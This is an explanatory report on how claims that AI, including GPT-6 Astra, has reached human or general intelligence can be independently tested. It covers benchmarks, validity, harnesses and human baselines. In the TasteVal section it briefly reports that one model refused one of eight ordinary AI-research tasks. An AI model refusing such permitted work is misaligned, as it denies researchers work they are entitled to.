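# Independent Testing of Claims That AI Has Reached or Passed Human Level

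## What is being claimed, and who measures it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive ability. Researchers long treated it as a distant goal. In September 2026 two prominent executives said that it had arrived, both referring to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. Such claims are hard to check because people mean different things by the term, and much of the published evidence comes from the companies that build and sell the systems. Independent testing is the attempt by people outside those companies to find out what an AI system can do, under what conditions, and how its performance compares with people's.

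### The statements by Brockman and Huang

At a press briefing on launch day, OpenAI president Greg Brockman suggested that Astra might mark the arrival of AGI and ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). He left listeners to decide for themselves. In an interview before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI a "blurry thing" and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for it, but did not give his own. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, however, consists of product features and test results, with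 no formal claim to have reached AGI.

Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) describes what Nvidia has at stake. The company invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and Huang's post promised 400,000 more chips. This was his second such declaration of the year. He had cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw for the first, according to TechSpot (2026).

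A financial interest in a claim doesn't make it false. The bigger problem is that neither man said much that can be checked. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found no definition, test or threshold in either statement. There is some dispute about whether Brockman offered a definition, because The Next Web credits him with OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans". But the remarks quoted in its report of the briefing, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), don't include that phrase. Even if he had it in mind, it would be little help to a tester because it doesn't specify which humans or which tasks.

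Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who regularly criticizes such announcements, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Information Age reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and had also said that it was "sort of" here.

### Three definitions of AGI

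According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, "artificial general intelligence" first meant a machine that could do anything a person can, including making coffee and fixing a car. Robotics fell behind, and most of the field narrowed the meaning to tasks a person could do at a computer. More recently, some have narrowed it again, to most of the economically valuable ones of those tasks.

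OpenAI's charter, its published statement of purpose, belongs to this last group. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, this means the system must be capable across many kinds of work and must do the work without a person directing each step. The definition doesn't specify whether to measure "most" by occupations, hours or wages, and each could give a different answer.

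The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds puzzle-like tests for AI, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill as efficiently as a human. This depends mainly on how much experience the system needs to master something new, and little on what it already knows. A program that had memorised every textbook but needed a million games to learn whist would not qualify.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and his co-authors count an AI as AGI if it matches the versatility and proficiency of a single well-educated adult. They measure separate abilities with the kind of test battery that psychologists give to people, so a serious weakness in one ability counts against the system however strong it is in the others.

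OpenAI's own results for Astra look different depending on which of these definitions one accepts. The company reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, though the figure depends heavily on the software around the model. Somebody who accepts ARC Prize's definition has reason to be impressed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports, however, that ARC Prize itself declined to call Astra AGI and pointed out that closed puzzle environments don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. The same announcement gives Astra 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a system can carry a business workflow across several applications. This much less flattering score is more relevant to the economic definition, but it isn't decisive, since OpenAI published no figure for office workers on the same tasks. OpenAI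 also has its own benchmark for economically valuable work, GDPval, but TechRepublic noted that the launch materials left it out. On the Hendrycks definition, the ARC-AGI-3 and AutomationBench results don't settle much, because an educated adult has many abilities that neither test measures.

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing how general a system is with how well it performs. Musser separates the two in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived with those early models. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI long before it was popular, says even today's systems don't qualify because they need so much data and computing power.

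Forrester accuses the critics of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped develop the Hendrycks definition, but he answered Huang using ten tasks from a bet, several of which Forrester thinks look more like superintelligence. AGI Society notes that Marcus and Miles Brundage had agreed that success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. The complaint has some merit, because a critic who changes definitions during an argument can never lose it. But Forrester's complaint doesn't support Huang's claim, which had no definition.

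### The basic terms, in an invented case

Suppose a company builds a model called Heron and announces that it plans rail journeys better than people do. A *model* is a trained program that turns an input, here a request for a journey, into an output, here a choice of ticket. The company tests Heron on 100 journeys, each with one cheapest valid ticket, and gives a point for each right answer. The journeys and the marking rule form a *benchmark*. Heron finds 91 of the tickets, so its *score* is 91%.

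Heron needs other software, called the *harness*, to take this test. The harness gives it the fare tables and a notebook to write in, and stops it when time runs out. When the company takes the notebook away, Heron's score drops to 74%. Whether the notebook counts as part of Heron depends partly on one's idea of intelligence. Brockman's interviewer at Stratechery wondered whether AGI requires a model that keeps learning after its training. Brockman thought it was a minor detail whether memories are stored inside the model or in a scratchpad, as long as the whole system learns and adapts.

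For comparison, the company gives the same journeys to 40 ticket clerks, whose average score of 84% is the *human baseline*. If it had tested passers-by at the station instead, the baseline might have been 50%, and the same system, Heron, would have looked far more impressive.

So far, all the evidence is *self-report*, meaning the company ran the tests and published the results. Then a passengers' association gets access to Heron and tests it on 100 journeys the company has never seen. Heron scores 79%. This is a *third-party evaluation*. It casts doubt on the 91%, but it doesn't yet show that Heron is worse than the clerks, who haven't tried the new journeys and might find them harder too.

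An *auditor* instead checks the company's records against a written standard. The auditor looks at whether the 91% came from the first run or the best of ten, whether any of the test journeys were in Heron's training data (*contamination*), and whether the clerks had the same fare tables as Heron. An audit may not involve running Heron.

According to the company's evidence from 100 particular journeys, Heron, using fare tables and a notebook, found the cheapest ticket more often than 40 clerks did on average. That is a *capability claim*, a statement that a system can do something at a stated level under stated conditions, and it is much narrower than what the company announced.

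### From a task to a public claim

A claim about human-level ability depends on seven things, roughly in this order.

1. The first is the choice of tasks, which may call for something narrower than the ability in the claim. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said of the original ARC test that there was nothing general about it, according to Science News.

2. Then come the people. A weak or badly matched group makes a system look strong, and even for one benchmark the human figures can lie far apart. TechRepublic puts the average human tester at 48% on ARC-AGI-3, whereas Business Standard writes that human testers solve essentially all of it. Both could be right, since a group can solve every game between them while the average member does poorly.

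3. The tester sets the conditions, which include the harness and the effort that goes into getting the model's best performance (*elicitation*), and an ordinary user may never see a result that depends on generous ones. By the company's own note, the scores in OpenAI's announcement are the maximum at any effort setting.

4. Repetition matters because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so that a lucky run can pass for a stable ability. On SRE-Bench, where the system has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four.

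5. Whoever marks the answers can pass wrong ones or fail right ones. The marker may itself be an AI model: for HealthBench Professional, one of its health benchmarks, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 as the grader.

6. At publication the developer can leave out or revise numbers that don't suit it. Live Science reports that OpenAI changed Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up, on an internal test) from 4.2% to 2.0% after the launch, and then changed it back. OpenAI's reply to questions about its revisions, relayed in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, was that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points.

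7. Last comes outside checking, which fails if the checkers lack access to the system or can't publish what they find.

Good work on the later items in this list does not correct a mistake near the top. If the tasks are wrong, repeating the test carefully only measures the wrong ability more precisely.

### Who does the measuring

Developers produce many of the published numbers. They have access to the model first, know best how to get it to perform well, and choose the tests. OpenAI's table for Astra mixes public benchmarks with internal ones, such as "Internal Design Tasks", which outsiders cannot repeat without the company's help. The table also includes rival models, some of which OpenAI tested itself.

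Several non-profit organisations, including ARC Prize, build benchmarks or run their own evaluations. Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how long a task an AI system can complete by itself. Developers like to cite such organisations to lend authority to their claims. OpenAI's announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling Astra the best model his organisation had tested. The announcement does not include his statement that ARC Prize was not claiming AGI, which appeared in Live Science and in his own blog post.

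Governments also test models, though the public learns little about it. US agencies examined Astra before its release. Brockman said they had found nothing for OpenAI to change, but he declined to elaborate when reporters pressed him on the process, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. The Next Web explains that his reassurance was weak because participation is voluntary and the executive order of June 2026 expressly states that it authorises no licensing or preclearance, so the agencies had no approval to withhold. On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, but only those already on the market.

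Academics design tests and criticize other people's. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Fortune (2026) that Astra's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. Science News reports a more general complaint from José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València that developers often publish a single accuracy figure per benchmark without breaking it down by type of question, so outsiders can't tell where the model struggles.

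Commercial firms publish rankings of models, and the best known in the Astra debate is Artificial Analysis. Its Intelligence Index combines many tests into one number. Astra scored 61, level with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Live Science presents this as contradicting OpenAI's results, which seems too strong because OpenAI printed nearly identical index scores in its own table, and a combined index can stay the same while a model improves a lot on some tests and gets worse on others. Astra also ranked well below its predecessor on the firm's version of GDPval, which covers workplace tasks from 44 occupations. That result bears more directly on the economic definition, but it compares models only with each other and doesn't show how any of them would do against the people who hold those jobs.

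## When a test result supports a claim about ability

Heron's score of 91% at finding cheap tickets could be accurate, and its maker could still be wrong to announce that it plans rail journeys better than people do. A good planner also knows that a passenger with a pushchair won't make a four-minute connection, and the test didn't cover anything like that. Measurement researchers call the link between a score and a conclusion drawn from it *validity*. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) defines it as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores. Validity therefore depends on how a score is interpreted, not on the test alone, so Heron's 91% is good evidence that it finds cheap tickets but poor evidence that it plans journeys well.

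### Three questions about a claim

Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues wrote the brief to condense their paper *Measurement to Meaning* (2025). They suggest asking what the claim is, what was tested, and what evidence connects the two.

The answer to the first question may be a *criterion*, which a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, or a *construct*, which nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. Accurate arithmetic is nearly all the evidence one needs to use a model as a calculator, but it is hardly any evidence that the model is intelligent. Problems usually arise when a developer measures a criterion but presents the result as proof of a construct. Stanford HAI gives the example of GPQA, a respected benchmark of multiple-choice science questions, which people often cite to show that a model can "reason".

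Researchers once used benchmarks mainly to compare methods. A training procedure that did better on ImageNet, a large collection of pictures to classify, tended to produce better models for other tasks too. Now they use benchmarks to judge the models themselves. Because a general-purpose model has no particular job to test it on, developers try to test broad skills that they assume will be useful everywhere, but a good test of "reasoning" is much harder to design than a good test of one specific job.

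### From an olympiad score to general intelligence

Suppose a model scores 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils with six problems worth seven points each. Its developer says it reasons like a mathematician, and a newspaper says it is generally intelligent. *Measurement to Meaning* focuses on five kinds of validity (content, criterion, construct, external and consequential), and each reveals a different gap between the score and these two claims.

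*Content validity* is the extent to which the tasks cover the ability in the claim. If the claim is only that the model can solve olympiad problems, the six problems cover it fairly well, although adding problems from other years would make a better sample. They cover much less of what mathematicians do, which includes deciding which questions are worth asking, inventing definitions, finding the mistake in a colleague's proof, and spending months on a conjecture that may be false. An olympiad contestant knows that a fairly short solution exists, so the developer would need to add tasks where the model can't assume this. OpenAI's statement that Astra has helped to solve long-standing open problems is closer to this kind of evidence, but "helped" leaves open who chose the problem and who had the main idea. To support a claim of general intelligence, the developer would also need a great many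 tasks from outside mathematics.

The next kind, *criterion validity*, is the extent to which a score agrees with or predicts another measure that people already trust. A university might treat an olympiad medal as a sign that a seventeen-year-old will be good at research, and it might well be right. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* explains why this reasoning doesn't carry over to machines. In high-income countries, IQ tests often predict how well people do in education and at work, but the abilities of AI systems don't come in the same bundles. A pupil who can do olympiad geometry can almost certainly also remember what her teacher said last week, but one can't assume this about a model. To show that olympiad scores predict research ability in models, the developer would have to compare many models and check whether those with better scores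 also produce research that mathematicians rate more highly. No such check is possible for general intelligence as a whole, because there is no trusted measure of it in machines.

Even if olympiad scores did predict good research, both might come from an enormous memory for published proofs. This is a problem of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. Testers can investigate it by changing details that shouldn't affect a model's performance and details that should. New names in an arithmetic problem shouldn't matter, yet Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites several studies in which paraphrases or changed names shifted models' scores drastically. Removing information that the answer depends on should matter a lot, but Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's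 arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, point to medical studies in which models stayed accurate with key inputs missing. Such models probably reached the answers by some means other than the medical reasoning the test was meant to measure. The olympiad model should be tested on reworded problems, new problems, and a few that a small alteration has made impossible, to see whether it notices. Supporting the newspaper's claim would also require showing the same flexibility in tasks unrelated to mathematics.

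A result has *external validity* if it holds outside the conditions of the test. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* notes that OpenAI evaluated Astra in research environments or through its programming interface, and that the company warns ChatGPT may behave differently because its instructions and tools differ. The olympiad model worked on precisely worded problems, so its developer should also test it on the vague problems that working mathematicians get, some of which rest on a false assumption. The range of conditions relevant to general intelligence is practically unlimited, so a tester can only sample it.

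*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people act on their interpretation of a score. An editor who believes that the model reasons like a mathematician might let it referee papers by itself. She should first want a trial that counts how many false proofs it accepts. A government that believes the newspaper might cut its budget for training teachers, and would need completely different evidence. Considering these consequences helps to decide how much evidence to demand, though one might doubt that this is really a kind of validity, since a score doesn't become less accurate when somebody uses it badly. Stanford HAI says that claims from benchmarks increasingly influence regulation, investment and the use of models in critical systems.

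### Separating ability from the size of a model

These requirements are hard for any single benchmark to meet. Kearns, in an Oxford master's thesis, notes that there are many benchmarks for abilities such as mathematical reasoning. Each has its own faults, such as wrong answer keys or contamination, but combining enough of them should give a better estimate than any one score.

Psychologists already do this for people, with *latent factor models*. If the people who do well on one test also tend to do well on two others, a single hidden ability may explain all three results. With one ability, the simplest version is:

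score on a test = weight of that test × ability + error

The weight reflects how strongly the test depends on the ability, and the error term absorbs whatever is peculiar to that test.

The method works less well for language models because they vary enormously in size. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. If children aged four to sixteen took a set of tests, the older ones would do better at nearly everything, and the analysis would find a strong "general ability" that was mostly age. Kearns finds that the main factor in language models' scores is similarly a proxy for size.

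Computer scientists have instead used *scaling laws*, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size. A newer version, which Kearns attributes to Ruan and colleagues, replaces size with a few numbers that summarise a model's benchmark scores. A statistical procedure picks these numbers so that the first explains as much of the variation between models as possible, the second explains as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Because size explains so much of the variation, the first number largely reflects size. The procedure also doesn't account for measurement error, so it treats the quirks of the particular benchmarks as part of the models' ability.

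Kearns combines the two approaches in what he calls the structured capabilities model. Size contributes to ability, and ability then contributes to scores. In simplified form:

ability = contribution of size + other differences between models

score on a test = weight of that test × ability + error

The equations now have a separate term for model size, so its effect is no longer counted as an ability. They also have separate terms for the errors of individual tests.

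He fitted his model and both older ones to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, using tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. His model fitted the data better than the latent factor model on measures that penalise needless complexity, and the suspicious factor that had stood in for size disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks he had left out of the fitting better than the scaling-law approach did. The second result is more impressive, because a model that had only learned the quirks of some benchmarks wouldn't predict others well.

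It's less clear how far this helps with claims about human-level ability. The analysis compares language models with one another and includes no people. It also requires knowing each model's size, which companies often keep secret for commercial models. And combining benchmarks only removes errors that differ between them. If every mathematics benchmark consists of short questions with known answers, combining fifty of them will give a very precise estimate of how well a model answers such questions, but somebody still has to argue that this ability should be called "mathematical reasoning".

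### Proposed tests of general intelligence, and what Astra has taken

In a broad comparison dated 10 September 2026, the AGI Society, a research association, compared the published evidence about Astra with tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's day. It also stated that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". The comparison is mainly useful for how it sorts the evidence. According to Diario TI, it distinguishes tests of Astra itself from results for earlier systems, from estimates, and from abilities for which it found no comparable test.

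Five of the proposals show how uneven the evidence is. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes one of them, the coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Another is the Marcus–Brundage list of ten tasks. Marcus guessed that Astra might manage one or two of them, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

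| Proposed test | What the system has to do | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game (Turing) | Converse like a human | Results from earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test | Create something that its designers can't account for through its design | Results from earlier GPT models only |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games | Direct test: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
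| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Complete at least eight of ten very different tasks | Marcus's estimate of one or two |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | None; published evaluations cover work at a computer |

On the published evidence, Astra has taken only one of these five tests, so it hasn't failed the other four. It did very well on the one it took, but that result is hard to record as a pass because ARC Prize, which published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, doesn't regard a top score as proof of AGI.

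The ARC-AGI-3 result is good evidence for a narrower claim, about efficient learning. ARC Prize checks whether a player finishes a level and also counts how many actions the player needs. AGI Society reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, though Diario TI adds that this covers the levels Astra completed with the more generous harness. If the test had recorded only completion, a system that finished with many wasted actions would have looked just as good. But Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test measures only "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", roughly the ability to reason on the fly and adjust quickly. He thinks the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

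Earlier GPT models give some reason to expect that Astra converses at least as well as they did, but this evidence is limited because new models don't improve at everything, as Astra's GDPval ranking shows. Marcus's estimate isn't a test result either, because no model has been tested on the list he helped to write.

People can also credit Astra with something another system did. Within days of the AGI statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that, by OpenAI's account, a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra helped formalise and verify it. Even if the proof is correct, it is stronger evidence of what OpenAI can build than of Astra's ability.

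The AGI Society concludes that the published evidence doesn't yet justify calling Astra AGI, according to Diario TI. Forrester thinks Astra is an early, "competent" form of AGI because it can learn, collaborate and build tools. But it admits that the learning it observed lasts only for a session, that the collaboration is still unreliable, and that the system needs close supervision. The two organisations could probably agree on most of what Astra has done, but they differ over how much of it a system must do to count as AGI.

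### The dispute in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that language models already have general intelligence. Their case, which doesn't depend on Astra, rests on several kinds of behaviour that support the same conclusion, including success in the Turing Test. This is a better argument than one from a single high score, because a trick that works in one test may not work in another. It's also more or less how people judge each other's intelligence, since they observe behaviour and don't inspect brains.

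Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer version on Marcus's website. They begin with the definition of AGI, which originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. They think Chen's group and others have replaced this with something easier. They cite Legg and Hutter, who in 2007 described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. They also cite Hendrycks and colleagues' *A Definition of AGI*, by which GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 57%. The history of the term shows that Chen's group need to defend their standard as well as the claim that the models meet it, though it can't settle what today's systems can do.

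Quattrociocchi and colleagues also think that success on benchmarks is weak evidence because developers can train for it. They add that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman reportedly passed the Turing Test by exploiting superficial conversational cues and gullible judges. They suggest that if these systems were generally intelligent, the effects on the economy would be obvious. As evidence that the effects are small, they cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that automation by AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. This seems to be the weakest part of the reply. Acemoglu's number is a forecast, and firms can take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, however capable it is. Two of the workplace studies the reply cites are from 2023, which is old for this purpose.

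The reply's most interesting argument is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, and could do so with photographs they hadn't seen before. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else. The reply also describes a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, though, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give confident answers even when the input flagged the uncertainty.

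These examples are good, but they don't support Quattrociocchi and colleagues' conclusion that similarity of behaviour provides "no insight" into the underlying processes. The researchers found the difference between people and models by looking at behaviour, namely how confident each was when the evidence was poor. Giving the pigeons a different task would reveal their limits in the same way. So the examples mostly show that Chen's group need evidence from a wider range of behaviour, especially in unfamiliar situations and where the right response is to admit ignorance.

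The remaining disagreements are about the definition and the burden of proof, and the second seems to matter more. Both sides accept that the models do well on many tests. Chen's group thinks this is enough to conclude that the models are generally intelligent, and that critics must then explain the results some other way. Quattrociocchi's group thinks whoever makes the claim must first show that the performance holds up in new conditions.

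A test could make some progress here if it produced the evidence that Quattrociocchi's group say is missing. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge designs any experience and doesn't reveal it in advance to the AI or its human competitor, so developers can't train for it. To fit this dispute, the judges should change the goal partway through some tasks and leave out essential information in others, then record whether each participant adapts to the new goal or notices the gap. They would need many tasks and several judges, since one judge's favourite puzzles might suit the AI or the human. Both sides of the dispute should also agree beforehand on how well the AI has to do compared with the people.

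If the AI did much worse than the people, Chen's group would have to explain why its varied successes elsewhere had been misleading. If it did as well, Quattrociocchi's group could still object that it works differently inside. If they did, no test of ability would satisfy them, and the disagreement would be about the meaning of "intelligence".

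## How to build a human baseline

Judging whether an AI does as well as people requires measuring how well people do, and many published measurements are poor. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of general-purpose AI models. They found the methods neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented for a robust comparison, even though claims of "super-human" performance depend on these baselines. Anka Reuel, who took part in the review, has made a similar complaint about the evaluations in Astra's system card.

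Wei and colleagues also drew up a checklist, based on research into measurement and AI evaluation, for designing, carrying out and reporting a baseline. Detailed reporting lets readers make allowances for a bad comparison. For example, a "human" score of 60% is hard to interpret on its own, but a reader who knows that it came from twelve unpaid students with ten minutes each can at least guess that motivated adults with more time would do better.

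### Which people, and how many

The claim being tested should determine which people the AI is compared with. Heron's maker compared its rail planner with ticket clerks, which is right if the claim is that Heron could do a clerk's job. If the claim is that Heron saves ordinary passengers money, passers-by at the station are a better comparison. Claims about AGI are harder to match with a population, because "human level" might mean the level of a typical adult, a well-educated one, or the best specialist in each field.

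The tester then has to recruit some of these people. The easiest to recruit are often students, colleagues and people on websites that pay study participants, and none of these groups is typical of adults in general. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AI system's results on four visual benchmarks and describes who produced the human result for each.

| Benchmark | People tested | Conditions |
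|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 members of the public | About ten per game, first attempt, at most 30 minutes |
| AI GameStore | 106 people from Prolific, a recruitment website | Ten games each, two minutes per game |
| GameWorld | Two computer science graduate students | All 170 tasks, 100 actions per task |
| BabyVision | 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree | All 388 questions |

Any of these results could appear in a chart under the label "human". The "novice" on GameWorld is a single computer science student, so when Han and colleagues report that their system outperforms the novice, they mean it outperforms that student. Computer science students probably learn a browser game faster than most adults, so the result may still be impressive. But with only one person tested, we can't tell whether the performance was typical or unlucky.

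How many people a baseline needs depends partly on the size of the difference. On the BabyVision puzzles that Han's team used, people scored about 92% and the system 63%, and 16 people are enough to show that it did worse than graduates do. Heron's lead over the clerks was only seven points (91% against 84%). Suppose the clerks' scores had a standard deviation of ten points, which would be normal for a test like this. With 40 clerks, the 95% confidence interval for their average runs from about 81% to 87%, so Heron is above it. With four clerks, it runs from about 68% to 100%, and Heron might be worse than the average clerk. (Heron's own score is uncertain too, because another 100 journeys would have given a slightly different one.)

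A larger sample is still biased if it is drawn from the same narrow group, such as ticket clerks. To support a claim about people in general, the tester has to recruit a varied group and then correct for whoever is missing. Google DeepMind has proposed to do this by calibrating results from a sample of adults to the world population.

### Pay, conditions and practice

People do badly at tests they don't care about. If participants earn the same however well they do, some will click through as fast as they can, which lowers the score the model has to beat. A bonus for good work helps, but it should reward the same thing the score measures. If Heron's maker paid the clerks for each journey they completed, correct or not, they would hurry and their average score would fall.

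The people should also have the same information and tools as the model. Heron had fare tables and a notebook, so the clerks need them too. They should not be able to use other tools. A participant at home can secretly ask a chatbot, and the human baseline then partly measures another AI.

Time is much harder to equalise, because models and people use it so differently. In AI GameStore, a person gets two minutes to play a game. The benchmark's standard procedure gives a model 120 decisions, one for each second of play, but the game pauses while the model works out each move. The people presumably had no such pause, so a model that beats them at a fast game may have won because it had longer to think.

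The human players' level of practice also matters. Of GameWorld's two students, one had never seen the games, while the other had studied the rules and practised the controls. The first is the right comparison for how quickly a system learns, and the second for how well it plays. It's harder to be sure that a model is a beginner. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their models came out after the public ARC-AGI-3 games, so the games could have been in the training data.

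### Average, median or best

The tester now has individual results and needs a single figure to compare with the model's score. If the clerks' scores roughly follow a bell curve, nine or ten of the 40 did better than Heron. The claim "Heron beats ticket clerks" would therefore be misleading, even though Heron beats the average clerk.

Testers who want a tougher standard sometimes use the best person's result, but that result depends on how many people they test. The best of 40 clerks will usually score higher than the best of four. Testers should also summarize the model's results the same way as the people's. A developer who compares the best of Heron's ten runs with the average clerk's result gives Heron an advantage unrelated to its skill at planning journeys.

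A human baseline can be a score or another measure, such as the time skilled people need for a task, which METR uses. Whatever the measure, the tester should publish the uncertainty in both the baseline and the model's result.

### Two expert baselines

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) needed experts because it measures a skill that few other people have. This skill, called experimental research taste, consists of choosing informative experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The benchmark has eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The participant, whether a person or a model, only proposes experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI model writes and runs the code, so slow programmers aren't at a disadvantage. Every participant gets the same coding model, which isn't told whether it is working for a person.

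One study recruited 24 researchers who had experience in the subject of their task and had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field and writing a short review, knowing only roughly what the problem would be. They then worked under the same limits as the models: 40 hours of computing on one high-end Nvidia chip and 120 hours overall. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two researchers attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

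Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did better than this baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same result, so a model that needs 20 hours of computing to match what the expert did with 40 has a multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changes the result. Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, had a multiplier of 1.68 on the other seven tasks, with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may be no better than the experts.

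The comparison put the models at a disadvantage, because their figures average six runs per task while the human figure is the best attempt. But 24 researchers over eight tasks is an average of only three per task, and the best of three experienced researchers can be far below the best in the field. The confidence interval probably doesn't reflect this, since it comes from resampling the tasks and the runs within them. Jaffe and Sherburn say that the multiplier depends on the skill of their experts, and that tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results may make the models look better than they would in ordinary research. Their result is good evidence that Opus 5.5 designs experiments more efficiently than the best of a few well-prepared specialists on tasks of this kind, but it doesn't show how the model compares with the world's leading researchers.

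The expert figure often quoted for Humanity's Last Exam is much vaguer. The exam has 2,500 difficult questions with known answers, in more than 100 subjects, and experts reportedly answer about 90% of them correctly. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) repeats the figure and compares it with 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the best result at the time. But the article gives no source for the 90% and doesn't mention how many experts there were, who they were or how long they had, so readers can't tell from it whether the figure was carefully measured.

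Even if the number is accurate, it describes experts "in their respective domains". The exam includes questions about Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology and the forces on a block sliding along a rail, and hardly anybody could answer 90% of such a mixture. The figure presumably describes a group of specialists who each answer only the questions in their own field, whereas the model has to answer all of them. This standard might be reasonable for a claim that a model knows as much as the world's experts combined, but it is far too high for AGI as Hendrycks and his co-authors define it, by comparison with a single educated adult.

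The choice of questions also widened the gap. Live Science reports that the exam's makers tested every proposed question on AI models and removed the ones the models could answer, but didn't remove the ones experts could answer. The best model's score of 8.3% at launch was therefore partly a result of this filtering. The filtering matters less for later models, but the exam still doesn't measure how much of all expert knowledge a model has.

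### Who took part in the ARC-AGI-3 study

The most important human baseline for the claims about Astra is ARC-AGI-3's. ARC Prize has published a great deal about it, including step-by-step records of people playing the public games.

The organisation tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It did not select them for skill or training, and it says it did not control for demographics. The sample therefore consists of people who could get to the centre, had an hour and a half to spare and found the pay worthwhile. They probably aren't a perfect cross-section of San Francisco, let alone of humanity, but they are much closer to ordinary adults than two graduate students or 24 AI researchers.

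Accounts of the study differ on how many people took part. The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458, and either could be rounded to "about 500". Neither document explains the difference. Testing took place several times a week during the games' development, so the two counts might come from different dates, or one might omit sessions that ARC Prize excluded. The pay figures are easier to reconcile. The paper gives a fee of $115 to $140, the other document gives about $130, and both add $5 for every game solved.

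The difference between 458 and 486 hardly affects the baseline, because only about ten people played each game. The paper gives the number as "exactly 10", but it ranges from 10 to 54 in the table ARC Prize published for the 25 public games. The paper also records 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, an average of seven per game. That average may be below ten partly because the paper counts a session as an attempt only if the player took more than 30 actions.

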